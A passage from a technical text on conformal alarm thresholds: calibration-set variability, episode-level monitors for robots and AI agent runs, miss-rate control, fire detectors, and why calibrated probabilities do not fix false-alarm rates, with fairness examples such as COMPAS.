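*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes ways to make better use of a small dataset. Cross-validation and bootstrap methods use the same normal cases for training and calibration by fitting the detector several times and scoring each case with models that did not train on it. This gives finer p-values, but the guarantees are weaker or depend on further assumptions. Another option replaces the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the scores. P-values can then be arbitrarily small, but the finite-sample guarantee no longer holds.

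### One calibration set can be unlucky

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. If a team collects 99 normal cases, sets one threshold and keeps it for a year, its actual false-alarm rate may be above or below the target for that whole year. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, illustrate the problem with many researchers who each gather their own data. The method works on average across them, but that may not be enough for an individual researcher.

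For continuous scores and independent cases, the spread of these rates has an exact formula. Describe each calibration case by the share of all normal cases that score higher than it does. For a randomly drawn normal case, this share is uniform between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate of the chosen threshold is the ℓth smallest of n such shares, and this quantity follows a Beta distribution:

false-alarm rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

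With n = 99 and k = 95, the alarm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points across calibration sets. Nine in ten calibration sets give a rate between 2% and 9%, and about 44% give a rate above 5%. With n = 999, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

The spread of the alarm rate relative to its target depends mainly on how many calibration cases lie at or above the threshold, which is roughly nα for n calibration cases and a target rate of α. Lower targets therefore need much larger calibration sets for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration cases, a 10% target is very unlikely to produce a rate above 12%, but a 1% target can quite easily produce one above 1.5%.

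For the mail filter, a calibration set of 1,980 legitimate emails and a 1% target put the threshold at the 1,962nd smallest score. Across possible calibration sets, the false-alarm rate averages 0.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. On 9,900 legitimate emails, the expected number of false alarms averages about 95, with a standard deviation of about 22 due to the random choice of calibration set alone. The error from a particular calibration set persists until the team changes the threshold.

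### Thresholds that hold for the set in hand

An operator who wants assurance about one particular threshold can move it up until it is probably high enough. Let q be the unknown score that exactly a share α of normal cases exceed. A threshold at the kth smallest calibration score is too low if it falls below q, and this happens when at most n − k calibration scores lie above q. Each calibration score has probability α of lying above q, so the chance of a bad threshold is a binomial tail:

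P(false-alarm rate > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k).

The operator picks an acceptable risk δ and takes the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ. For 99 cases and a 5% target, the probability that at most two scores lie above q is 12.2%, and the probability that at most one does is 3.9%. With δ = 10%, the threshold is therefore the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th.

| Normal cases | Rank for a 5% average | Middle 90% of false-alarm rates | Rank for 90% assurance of at most 5% | Average rate at that rank |
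|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95th | 2.0–9.0% | 98th | 2.0% |
| 999 | 950th | 3.9–6.2% | 959th | 4.1% |
| 9,999 | 9,500th | 4.6–5.4% | 9,528th | 4.7% |

With 99 calibration cases, the assurance removes more than half of the permitted false alarms, but also some detections. With 9,999, its effect is small. The assurance also raises the minimum size of the calibration set. At 90% assurance, a 5% target needs 45 normal cases instead of 19, and a 1% target needs 230 instead of 99.

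The binomial choice covers one value of α fixed in advance. If the operator might try several thresholds or change the target later, the assurance has to cover all of them together. Bates and colleagues find upper limits that, with probability 1 − δ, hold for every position in the sorted calibration set at the same time, and they replace each p-value with the limit for its position. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377. A limit for that position alone would be about 0.031, so roughly half of the increase comes from allowing the threshold to be chosen afterwards. The smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so a 1% target remains usable. These high-probability methods assume independent cases, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

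### Alarms over a whole episode

A robot monitor produces a score at every step of a run, and one alarm stops the robot. If the operator calibrates the threshold so that scores exceed it on 1% of normal *steps*, far more than 1% of normal *runs* may be interrupted. For a run of 100 steps with independent scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Neighbouring steps usually have similar scores, which lowers this chance, but the per-step rate alone is not enough to calculate by how much.

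The remedy is to treat each run as one case. The rank formula then sets the threshold from the highest score in each successful calibration run. A run's highest score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one of its steps does, so the monitor can still sound the alarm live at the first crossing. The false-alarm rate is now the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. The sample size is also the number of runs, so 99 runs of 100 steps each provide 99 cases, not 9,900.

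A constant threshold can miss unusual scores when normal scores rise and fall during a task. If successful runs get higher risk scores while the gripper is closing on an object, that phase sets the threshold for the entire run, which may be too high to catch an unusual score in another phase. *Functional conformal prediction* uses a threshold that changes over time. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) build this threshold from successful runs only, after padding shorter runs to a common length by repeating their last score.

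- They put 30% of the calibration runs into one group and compute the mean score μ(t) at each step t.
- In the same group, they leave out runs with extreme deviations and take the largest remaining distance from the mean at each step as the spread σ(t).
- For each run in the other 70%, they compute (score − μ(t)) / σ(t) at every step and keep the run's highest value.
- They take the (1 − α) quantile of these highest values, h, and set the threshold at μ(t) + h·σ(t).

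If successful runs average 0.10 with a spread of 0.05 at step 10, and 0.40 with a spread of 0.20 at step 50, then h = 1.5 gives thresholds of 0.175 and 0.70. A score of 0.3 would trigger an alarm at step 10 but not at step 50.

The proof is the same as for episode maxima. The first group only defines a new way of scoring runs, and the second group supplies the ranks. The exact guarantee requires h to be the score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among the N runs of the second group. N is smaller than before because the first 30% of the runs no longer count toward it.

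Park and colleagues' detector is a small recurrent network that takes a robot model's internal action representations as input. It learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, without being given the time a failure began. Park and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold for this detector on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with the robot models OpenVLA and π₀. The figures are *balanced accuracies* in percent, each the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm.

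| Threshold | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π₀, familiar tasks | π₀, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.7 |
| Constant conformal | 85.0 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Time-varying conformal | 85.2 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 89.2 |

The time-varying threshold made a large difference for π₀ and almost none for OpenVLA. Balanced accuracy combines false alarms and missed failures, so the table does not show whether false alarms stayed within the target. The conformal figures are averages over α = 15%, 20% and 25%. These targets were loose, since even the strictest allowed false alarms on about one successful run in seven.

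Podolinsky and colleagues got the opposite result with their own monitor on LIBERO-X, a larger simulated benchmark. At a 20% false-alarm target on familiar tasks, the constant threshold detected 72.9% of failures by the time they became apparent, while the time-varying one detected 54.4%. Their realized false-alarm rates were 19.2% and 18.0%. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because Park and colleagues' balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any point in a failed run. How much a detector's scores drift during successful runs probably also matters. Both thresholds carry the same guarantee, so an operator can try both on a separate validation set and keep the one that detects more failures.

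### Controlling missed alarms instead

If missing a danger is worse than raising a needless alarm, the operator can reverse the roles of the two classes. The calibration set then contains n cases that deserved an alarm. The threshold is the score at rank ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ from the bottom, and any score at or above it raises an alarm. For 99 harmful cases and a target miss rate of 5%, this is the fifth-lowest score. A new harmful case is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others, so it scores below the threshold at most 5% of the time. This method doesn't control the false-alarm rate, because it sets the threshold without using normal cases.

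Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this to warning systems for drivers and for a grasping robot. In the driving case, a simulator predicts where nearby cars will go, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance to the nearest one is too small. A situation counts as dangerous if the actual distance later falls below a set limit. Poor predictions raise the false-alarm rate but do not affect the guarantee on misses. Luo and colleagues report that the guarantee held in both applications, with fewer than 1% false alarms in many setups.

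They emphasize that this takes little data, roughly 1/α dangerous cases. Their example is a 5% miss rate from 30 samples. This seems impossible, because a system that misses 5% of dangers would still catch all 30 about 21% of the time, so catching all 30 is not strong evidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

The conformal guarantee is weaker than such a proof. With 30 dangerous cases, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and the alarm misses 3.2% of new dangers on average. For any one calibration set, there is a 21% chance that the miss rate exceeds 5%, the same 21% as before. Luo and colleagues say the guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because failures can be correlated and several may occur together. They did not find strong correlation between failures in two real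 driving datasets.

With n dangerous cases for calibration, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is again 1/(n + 1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how this limit matters when failures are scarce, using a quadcopter warning system fitted to 25 unsafe flights. Its nearest-neighbour method uses all 25 both to recognize danger and to set the threshold, so it can guarantee a miss rate of 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest had to set aside 10 of the 25 for calibration, so its minimum was 1/11, or 9.1%. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test flights, the miss-rate guarantee held whether the method used safe flights, unsafe flights or both, but using both produced fewer false alarms.

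### A fire detector with a fixed miss rate

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested the same idea on 4,306 images from the D-Fire dataset. The two detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, are small public models that draw boxes around suspected fire or smoke and give each box a confidence. The simplest image score is the highest confidence of any box, which reduces many boxes to one number, just as an episode maximum does for many steps.

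With a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. To reach a 5% miss rate, YOLOv8n typically needed a threshold of 0.277 and YOLOv5s one of 0.420. Sandireddy split the images in half at random 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The average miss rate was at or just below the target in every configuration.

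| Target miss rate | YOLOv8n, highest box | YOLOv8n, ignoring tiny boxes | YOLOv5s, highest box | YOLOv5s, ignoring tiny boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 19.1% | 6.9% | 21.9% |

Lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% multiplies false alarms by at least four. The extra fires it has to catch are small or distant, and in some images the detector draws no box, so the score is zero. Discarding tiny boxes to reduce noise removes the only evidence of fire in some of these images, and the threshold then has to drop almost to zero to catch them. A third rule, which combines the three most confident boxes, gave the lowest false alarm rates at the 5% target, 1.9% for YOLOv8n and 1.2% for YOLOv5s.

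The experiment uses random halves of one dataset, which are exchangeable by construction. It therefore confirms that the procedure works as proved, but it cannot show how well the thresholds would work on a new set of cameras.

The study also found that the guarantee held on average but not for every kind of image. At the 5% target with the highest-box rule, both detectors caught more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% (YOLOv8n) and 91.4% (YOLOv5s) of those with smoke alone. This is a problem for early warning because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. False-alarm guarantees have the same weakness. A mail filter could meet its 1% target overall while flagging 10% of legitimate invoices. Setting a separate threshold for each category solves the problem if the system can identify the category before applying the threshold, but each category then needs its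 own calibration set.

### Controlling both errors at once

With a single threshold, fixing the false-alarm rate determines the miss rate, so it may be impossible to meet targets for both. Podolinsky and colleagues use a procedure called *Learn then Test* to check whether any threshold meets both. They run two binomial tail tests on each threshold in a grid of 181. One compares the number of successful calibration runs that caused an alarm with the permitted false-alarm rate, and the other compares the number of failures not caught in time with the permitted miss rate. A threshold passes only if both counts are low enough to be convincing evidence that it meets the targets. If none passes, the procedure returns no threshold.

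Each test uses a significance level of 0.0025, so that the whole search has at most a 10% chance of accepting any bad threshold. With 80 successful runs and a 20% false-alarm target, a threshold passes the first half of the test only if at most six of the runs (7.5%) caused an alarm.

The LIBERO-X evaluation consisted of 14 experiments, each with 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration. At a 10% false-alarm target, the procedure certified no threshold in any experiment. At 20%, it certified a threshold in seven experiments, with a guarantee that the monitor would catch at least 35% of failures in time. On familiar tasks, both the false-alarm guarantee and the detection guarantee held in all seven. The false-alarm rate averaged 10.4%, about half the target, and the monitor caught 58.1% of failures in time.

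In the same experiments, the ordinary constant threshold met the 20% false-alarm target in only 57% of cases. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. That is a fair warning to operators, but the result does not mean that the method failed, because its guarantee concerns the average false-alarm rate, which was 19.2%. With calibration sets of this size, theory predicts that only somewhat more than half of the thresholds will meet the target. The measured rates had a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. Random variation in the calibration set and in an equally small test set would together produce a standard deviation of about 6.3 points.

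### Checking a calibrated alarm

The basic check is to run the monitor on fresh normal cases, not used in training or calibration, and report the alarm rate with a confidence interval. Suppose a team calibrates a threshold for a 5% alarm rate on 99 normal cases and later finds 36 alarms among 500 fresh ones. The observed rate is 7.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5.2% to 9.8%.

The team can conclude that this threshold probably produces more than 5% false alarms, but not that it made a mistake in the procedure or that the data have changed, because a calibration set of 99 cases often yields a rate of 7% by chance. If the rate is unacceptable, the team can recalibrate with more cases. To check the procedure itself, the team would have to repeat it many times with different calibration sets, as Sandireddy did with 200 random splits.

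Checking a strict target also takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 fresh normal cases with no alarms, or more cases if any alarms occur. For episode-level alarms, each case is again a whole run.

A fuller check is to see whether the p-values of fresh normal cases are spread evenly, with about 10% at or below 0.1 and about half at or below 0.5. Too many small values mean that new normal cases look more suspicious than the calibration cases did, so the false alarm rate will exceed its target. Too many large values mean the reverse, or that many scores are tied. A histogram of the p-values shows roughly what the false alarm rate would be at every target.

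Standard tests of uniformity can mislead here because they assume independent p-values. These p-values all come from the same calibration set, so an unrepresentative set shifts them together. Bates and colleagues calculated this effect for Fisher's test, a common way of combining p-values to judge whether a whole batch is normal. When samples are large and there are three new cases for every calibration case, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. A simple alternative is a two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the calibration scores directly with the fresh normal scores and allows for chance variation in both.

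The report should also give the detection rate at the same threshold, because a monitor that never fires would pass a check of false alarms alone. The rate should come with a confidence interval and the number of harmful cases tested. For example, if the monitor catches 40 of 50 known harmful emails, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If the monitor is meant to interrupt something, the report should also give the number of alarms on harmful cases that came early enough to act on.

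## Calibrated probabilities without a controlled false-alarm rate

If every email that a calibrated classifier gives at least a 99% probability of harm is flagged, at most 1% of the flagged emails are legitimate. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of legitimate emails that are flagged, so it also depends on how many emails are flagged and how many legitimate emails there are. This threshold therefore does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and cannot replace the ranking procedure.

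### A filter that can only flag everything or nothing

The filter that gives all 10,000 emails the base rate of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.01 or lower flags every email, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. Any higher threshold flags none and makes both rates zero, which is the only way to meet a 1% false-alarm target with this filter. Ranking the scores doesn't help, because each new email ties with the whole calibration set and gets a p-value of 1.

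Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) use a predictor of this kind in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* to argue that a risk score must also separate positive from negative cases. Recalibration can't create that separation. Temperature scaling changes the scores but keeps their order, so the filter can reach the same combinations of false-alarm rate and detection rate as before. Isotonic regression can remove some of these combinations by merging neighbouring scores.

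### Flagging half of all successful runs

Even an informative score can mislead someone who uses it this way. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from monitoring AI agents, which carry out a task in a series of steps such as searches and calculations. A *verifier*, often another language model, estimates the probability that the run will succeed. The direction of the score is therefore reversed here. A successful run is the normal case, a low score is suspicious, and an alarm marks a run as unsuccessful.

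In the example, the verifier scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and the other 1% at 0.5, and both scores are calibrated. These are the expected results for 100,000 runs.

| Success score | Runs | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99,000 | 495 | 98,505 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| All runs | 100,000 | 995 | 99,005 |

A team that wants to flag at most 1% of successful runs decides to flag every run with a score at or below 0.01. This flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 49.7%. The team has limited the share of alarms that are wrong to 1%, rather than the share of successful runs that are flagged. Only 0.5% of the 99,000 alarms are wrong, but successful runs are so rare that these errors include about half of them.

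No other threshold rescues the team. With only two scores, it can flag no successful runs, 49.7% of them or all of them.

### What calibration guarantees at a threshold

Calibration does limit the errors of an alarm, but the limit depends on the base rate. Let S again be a calibrated probability of harm, and suppose the filter flags every email with S ≥ t. The share of flagged emails that are harmful equals their average score, and each of those scores is at least t, so

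precision = E[S | S ≥ t] ≥ t.

By the same argument, the share of unflagged emails that are harmful is below t. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove both statements. They also prove the converse, that any yes-or-no classifier satisfying the two conditions could have come from some calibrated score with its threshold at t. So an operator who knows only that the score is calibrated and the threshold is t can conclude nothing more about the alarms.

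For the false-alarm rate, take a flagged email with score S. The probability that it is legitimate is 1 − S. Adding this up over the flagged emails and dividing by the share of legitimate emails gives

false-alarm rate = E[(1 − S) · 1{S ≥ t}] / (1 − π),

where 1{S ≥ t} is 1 for a flagged email and 0 for any other. Because S is at least t for flagged emails, 1 − S is at most S(1 − t)/t. The average of S · 1{S ≥ t} is the share of all emails that are both harmful and flagged, which cannot exceed π. Therefore

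false-alarm rate ≤ π(1 − t) / (t(1 − π)).

If the detection rate is known, multiplying the right-hand side by it gives a tighter limit, equivalent to one of Reich and Vijaykumar's inequalities. If the detection rate is unknown, the highest possible false-alarm rates are as follows.

| Threshold t | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 30% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 11.1% | 42.9% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.25% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 25% |
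| 0.95 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Calibrated filters can have very different false-alarm rates at the same threshold. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 emails are harmful, and a filter gives a probability of harm of 0.5 to 6,000 emails, including all the harmful ones, and 0 to the rest. This filter is calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 3,000 of the 7,000 legitimate emails, or 42.9%. A filter that gives 1 to every harmful email and 0 to every legitimate one is also calibrated, but it flags no legitimate emails at that threshold. At this base rate, a calibrated filter with a threshold of 0.5 can therefore have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 42.9%.

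The table also shows when the shortcut of flagging at a probability of 1 − α works. The limit is at most 1 − t whenever π/(1 − π) is at most t. For t = 0.99, this covers base rates up to about 49.7%. On the mail server, flagging at 0.99 would therefore keep false alarms under 1% if the scores were exactly calibrated. But this threshold would be about a hundred times stricter than the operator asked for, allowing roughly one false alarm among the 9,900 legitimate emails. A threshold just above 0.5 would also meet the 1% target and could catch many more harmful emails. In Sadhuka and colleagues' example, 99% of runs should trigger an alarm, and the formula's limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the false-alarm rate.

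### Reading the false-alarm rate off the scores

An operator with exactly calibrated scores can calculate the false-alarm rate at every threshold from the distribution of scores, instead of relying on these limits. This requires no labeled emails, because the formula for the rate uses only the scores and π, which is the average score. Suppose a filter produces these scores.

| Score | Emails | Expected harmful | Expected legitimate |
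|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| about 0.0006 | 9,780 | 6 | 9,774 |

Flagging at a threshold of 0.9 gives 6 expected false alarms among 9,900 legitimate emails, or 0.06%. Flagging at 0.5 gives 36, or 0.36%, and flagging at 0.1 gives 126, or 1.27%. An operator with a 1% false-alarm target would choose 0.5 and expect to catch 84 of the 100 harmful emails.

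The number of false positives can be estimated by adding up one minus the calibrated probability over all flagged cases. NannyML, an open-source Python library, includes this method under the name *confidence-based performance estimation*. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) applies it where the true classes are unknown.

The estimate depends entirely on correct calibration. Suppose only 12 of the 60 emails scored 0.5 in the table are harmful, instead of 30. The real false-alarm rate at that threshold is then 54 out of 9,918, or 0.54%, about 1.5 times the estimate. Yet the expected calibration error over all 10,000 emails is only 0.0018, because only those 60 are affected, and an auditor would probably describe the filter as very well calibrated.

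The share of all emails that are false alarms can differ from the estimate by up to the calibration error of the harm scores, measured without binning. An error of 0.1% would be tolerable for a 1% target. Guard models have average ECEs of around 10% or higher, so the discrepancy could be several times the target.

Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, use the same formula for a different purpose, to check whether medical risk predictions are calibrated. A *ROC curve* plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. They draw one curve from patients' actual outcomes and another from the predicted risks alone. If the model is calibrated, the two curves converge as the sample grows, so a gap too large to be due to chance is evidence of miscalibration.

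One of their constructed examples shows the danger of having only the second curve. The model starts with an *AUC* of 0.740, meaning it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 74.0% of the time. In a new population, the predictor's effect on the outcome is half as strong, and the real AUC falls to 0.641. The curve computed from predicted risks doesn't change, so someone without outcome data from the new population would see no sign of a problem.

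Fitting a correction to a model's scores calibrates them only approximately. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression gives a finite-sample guarantee on the false-alarm rate. They tested this on public email collections with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. They set each threshold at the matching quantile of the corrected scores in a validation set, rather than at a probability of 0.99, then counted false alarms among 3,911 legitimate test emails.

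With isotonic regression, the false-alarm rate was 1.3% for a fine-tuned BERT model, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. BERT raised about 51 false alarms instead of 39, which could easily be chance, since the validation set had only 1,705 legitimate emails. Chance cannot plausibly explain Claude's 4.0%. Claude returned only 11 distinct scores, so many emails shared each one, and the threshold probably fell on a shared score and flagged every email with that score. Bista and colleagues found that raw, temperature-scaled and isotonic scores all gave the same result for Claude, because the corrections changed the values of the 11 scores without separating emails that shared one.

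### Why repeated checks make it worse

So far, the monitor has judged each case once, but an agent monitor usually checks after every step. False alarms then accumulate over a run, as the previous section showed. Repeated checks can also undermine the precision guarantee that calibrated probabilities provide.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs will succeed if left to finish, and a verifier checks each run five times. At every check, it gives 200 runs a success probability of 0.1, of which 20 will succeed, and the other 800 a probability of 0.6, of which 480 will succeed. The verifier is therefore calibrated at each check. If a team used only one check and stopped the runs flagged at 0.1, it would stop 20 of the 500 runs that would have succeeded, or 4%, and 90% of its alarms would be correct.

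Now suppose the team checks all five times. The same 180 unsuccessful runs get the low score at every check, but a different 20 successful runs get it each time. The team stops 100 successful runs, which raises the false-alarm rate from 4% to 20%, and it still catches only 180 unsuccessful runs. Of its 280 alarms, 64% are correct, although each came with a calibrated 90% probability of failure.

This happens because the verifier is calibrated for all runs that score 0.1 at a given check, but not for the runs that score 0.1 for the first time at that check. At the fifth check, all the unsuccessful runs with that score have already been stopped, so the 20 new alarms are all false. The precision guarantee would hold if each probability accounted for the run's whole history of scores. Then a run that dropped to 0.1 for the first time at the fifth check would have a 10% chance of success. Ordinary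 calibration tests do not cover this, because they evaluate each score separately.

### The E-valuator experiment

Sadhuka and colleagues tested several ways of turning verifier scores into alarms on six datasets. Three contain mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME), and the others contain questions on general knowledge (HotpotQA), medicine (MedQA) and a range of other subjects (MMLU-Pro). In two of the three pairings of agent and verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5 judged a tool-using agent, either Aviary or OctoTools, by stating a probability of success after each tool call. In the third, a separately trained *process-reward model*, which scores individual steps of reasoning, judged Claude Sonnet 4.

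In each case, 50 random splits assigned 20% of the data to calibration and the rest to testing.

- The raw verifier flagged a run if its stated success probability ever fell below α.
- The calibrated verifier applied the same rule after isotonic regression.
- The rank-thresholded verifier took the most suspicious score from each successful calibration run and set a high-probability threshold on these values.
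- E-valuator set its threshold in the same way, but on an estimate of how much more typical the scores so far were of unsuccessful runs than of successful ones.

On HotpotQA, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%, three of the methods gave these results.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |
| Rank-thresholded verifier | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

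The raw verifier stopped three in five of the runs that would have succeeded. The verifier calibrated with isotonic regression also failed to keep false alarms below the target. E-valuator and the rank-thresholded verifier both stayed within the target on all six datasets.

On MATH, calibration alone could not guarantee that the false-alarm rate would stay within the 50% target. The agent solved 57% of the problems and failed on 43%. Even with perfect calibration and a single check per run, flagging every success probability of 0.5 or less could stop up to 75% of the successful runs. The calibrated verifier's false-alarm rate did exceed the target on this dataset.

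The experiment fairly tests the shortcut, but not everything calibrated probabilities can do. None of the methods estimated the false-alarm rate from the distribution of scores and chose the threshold accordingly, as a careful user would. The verifiers were also weak. On HotpotQA the AUC was 0.654 and the ECE was 13.7%, so the raw verifier's failure there reflects poor calibration as well as the wrong rule. On MedQA, where the ECE was only 2.1%, the raw verifier kept false alarms below the target. Better calibration may have helped, but the failure rate and the number of checks per run also matter, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

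The detection rates in the table are also hard to compare directly, because the methods operated at different false-alarm rates. The rank-thresholded verifier's false-alarm rate was less than a third of the permitted level, and a looser threshold would have caught more failures. The rate was probably this low because a language model asked for a probability tends to repeat a few round numbers. If many successful runs share the same worst score, a threshold must flag all of them or none. E-valuator combines the scores from several steps, which distinguishes runs more finely and makes more thresholds available.

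### Groups with different base rates

The dependence on base rates has a further consequence when one threshold serves several groups. For any alarm,

false-alarm rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that two groups with different base rates cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false-alarm rate, unless the detector raises no false alarms or catches nothing. Suppose 10% of the mail sent to an accounts department is harmful, compared with 1% elsewhere in the company. If the filter has 80% precision and an 80% detection rate in both places, it flags 2.2% of the legitimate mail in accounts and 0.2% of it elsewhere. Legitimate mail to accounts is therefore eleven times as likely to be flagged, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both places.

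Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool US courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both claims. The reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and detection rate were both 65% in each group, for example, the difference in reoffending rates alone would lead to false-alarm rates of 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

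Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about scores without a threshold. They require scores to be calibrated within each group and to have equal averages across groups, both among people who reoffend and among those who do not. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

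A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so πy + (1 − π)x = π, which rearranges to

π(1 − y) = (1 − π)x.

If calibrated scores have the same average in both groups for people who reoffend, and also for people who do not, the groups must have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone who reoffends scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. For example, if the base rates are 51% and 39% and people who reoffend average 0.6 in both groups, people who do not reoffend must average 0.42 in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

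The impossibility in these theorems applies when calibration and equal error rates are both required of the same output, either the score or the yes-or-no decision. Petersen and colleagues reject the common reading that calibrated scores can never produce equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar show that a score calibrated within each group can sometimes give equal error rates at one shared threshold, as in this example with 1,000 people per group.

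| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.81, given to 506 people | 0.72, given to 434 people |
| Lower score | 0.21, given to 494 people | 0.14, given to 566 people |
| Detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

Both groups' scores are calibrated, apart from rounding, and both error rates match, but precision differs. A flagged person has an 81% risk in one group and a 72% risk in the other. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the COMPAS data with a threshold of 0.54 and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Whether such scores exist depends on the base rates, the threshold and how informative the data are. They also have to be constructed deliberately, which usually discards some information about individuals.

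An operator who only wants the same false-alarm rate in every group can set a separate threshold for each group, as described in the previous section. The drawback is that the same score can then raise an alarm in one group and not in another, even when it corresponds to the same probability of harm in both.

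## A controlled false-alarm rate on top of miscalibrated probabilities

An alarm can meet its false-alarm target even when every probability it uses is wrong. The conformal procedure uses only the rank of a new score among scores from normal cases, so it works the same way whether a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 99% or an 80% chance of harm.

### The same alarms before and after a correction

Suppose the mail filter is overconfident, and only 80% of the emails it scores at 0.99 are harmful. Temperature scaling with T = 3.3 corrects this by turning 0.99 into about 0.80. The operator targets a 1% false-alarm rate and has 999 legitimate calibration emails, so the filter raises an alarm when an email scores higher than the tenth-highest calibration score. Here are five new emails.

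| Raw score | Score after temperature scaling | Calibration emails scoring at least as high | p-value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 9 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 24 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 79 | 0.080 | No |

If the tenth-highest calibration score was 0.96, the correction moves the threshold to about 0.72, and the same three emails exceed it. The third column stays the same because the correction applies one strictly increasing function g to the new email and to all the calibration emails, and

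g(sᵢ) ≥ g(s(x)) exactly when sᵢ ≥ s(x).

The p-values therefore stay the same, and so do the alarms at every target level, whether or not g improves the probabilities. The same temperature raises a score of 0.01 to 0.20, which is far too high if nearly all the emails with that score are legitimate, but the alarms don't change. Cubing the scores or multiplying them by 1,000 wouldn't change the alarms either.

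In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this property for a comparison of 37 models that match images with text. The models' similarity scores are on different scales, so the researchers set a separate cutoff for each model, above which it counts as recognizing a concept. They calibrated every cutoff on the same 2,000 background images with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, and the cutoffs ranged from 0.10 to 0.58. Rescaling a model's scores with any strictly increasing function would have changed its cutoff but none of its decisions.

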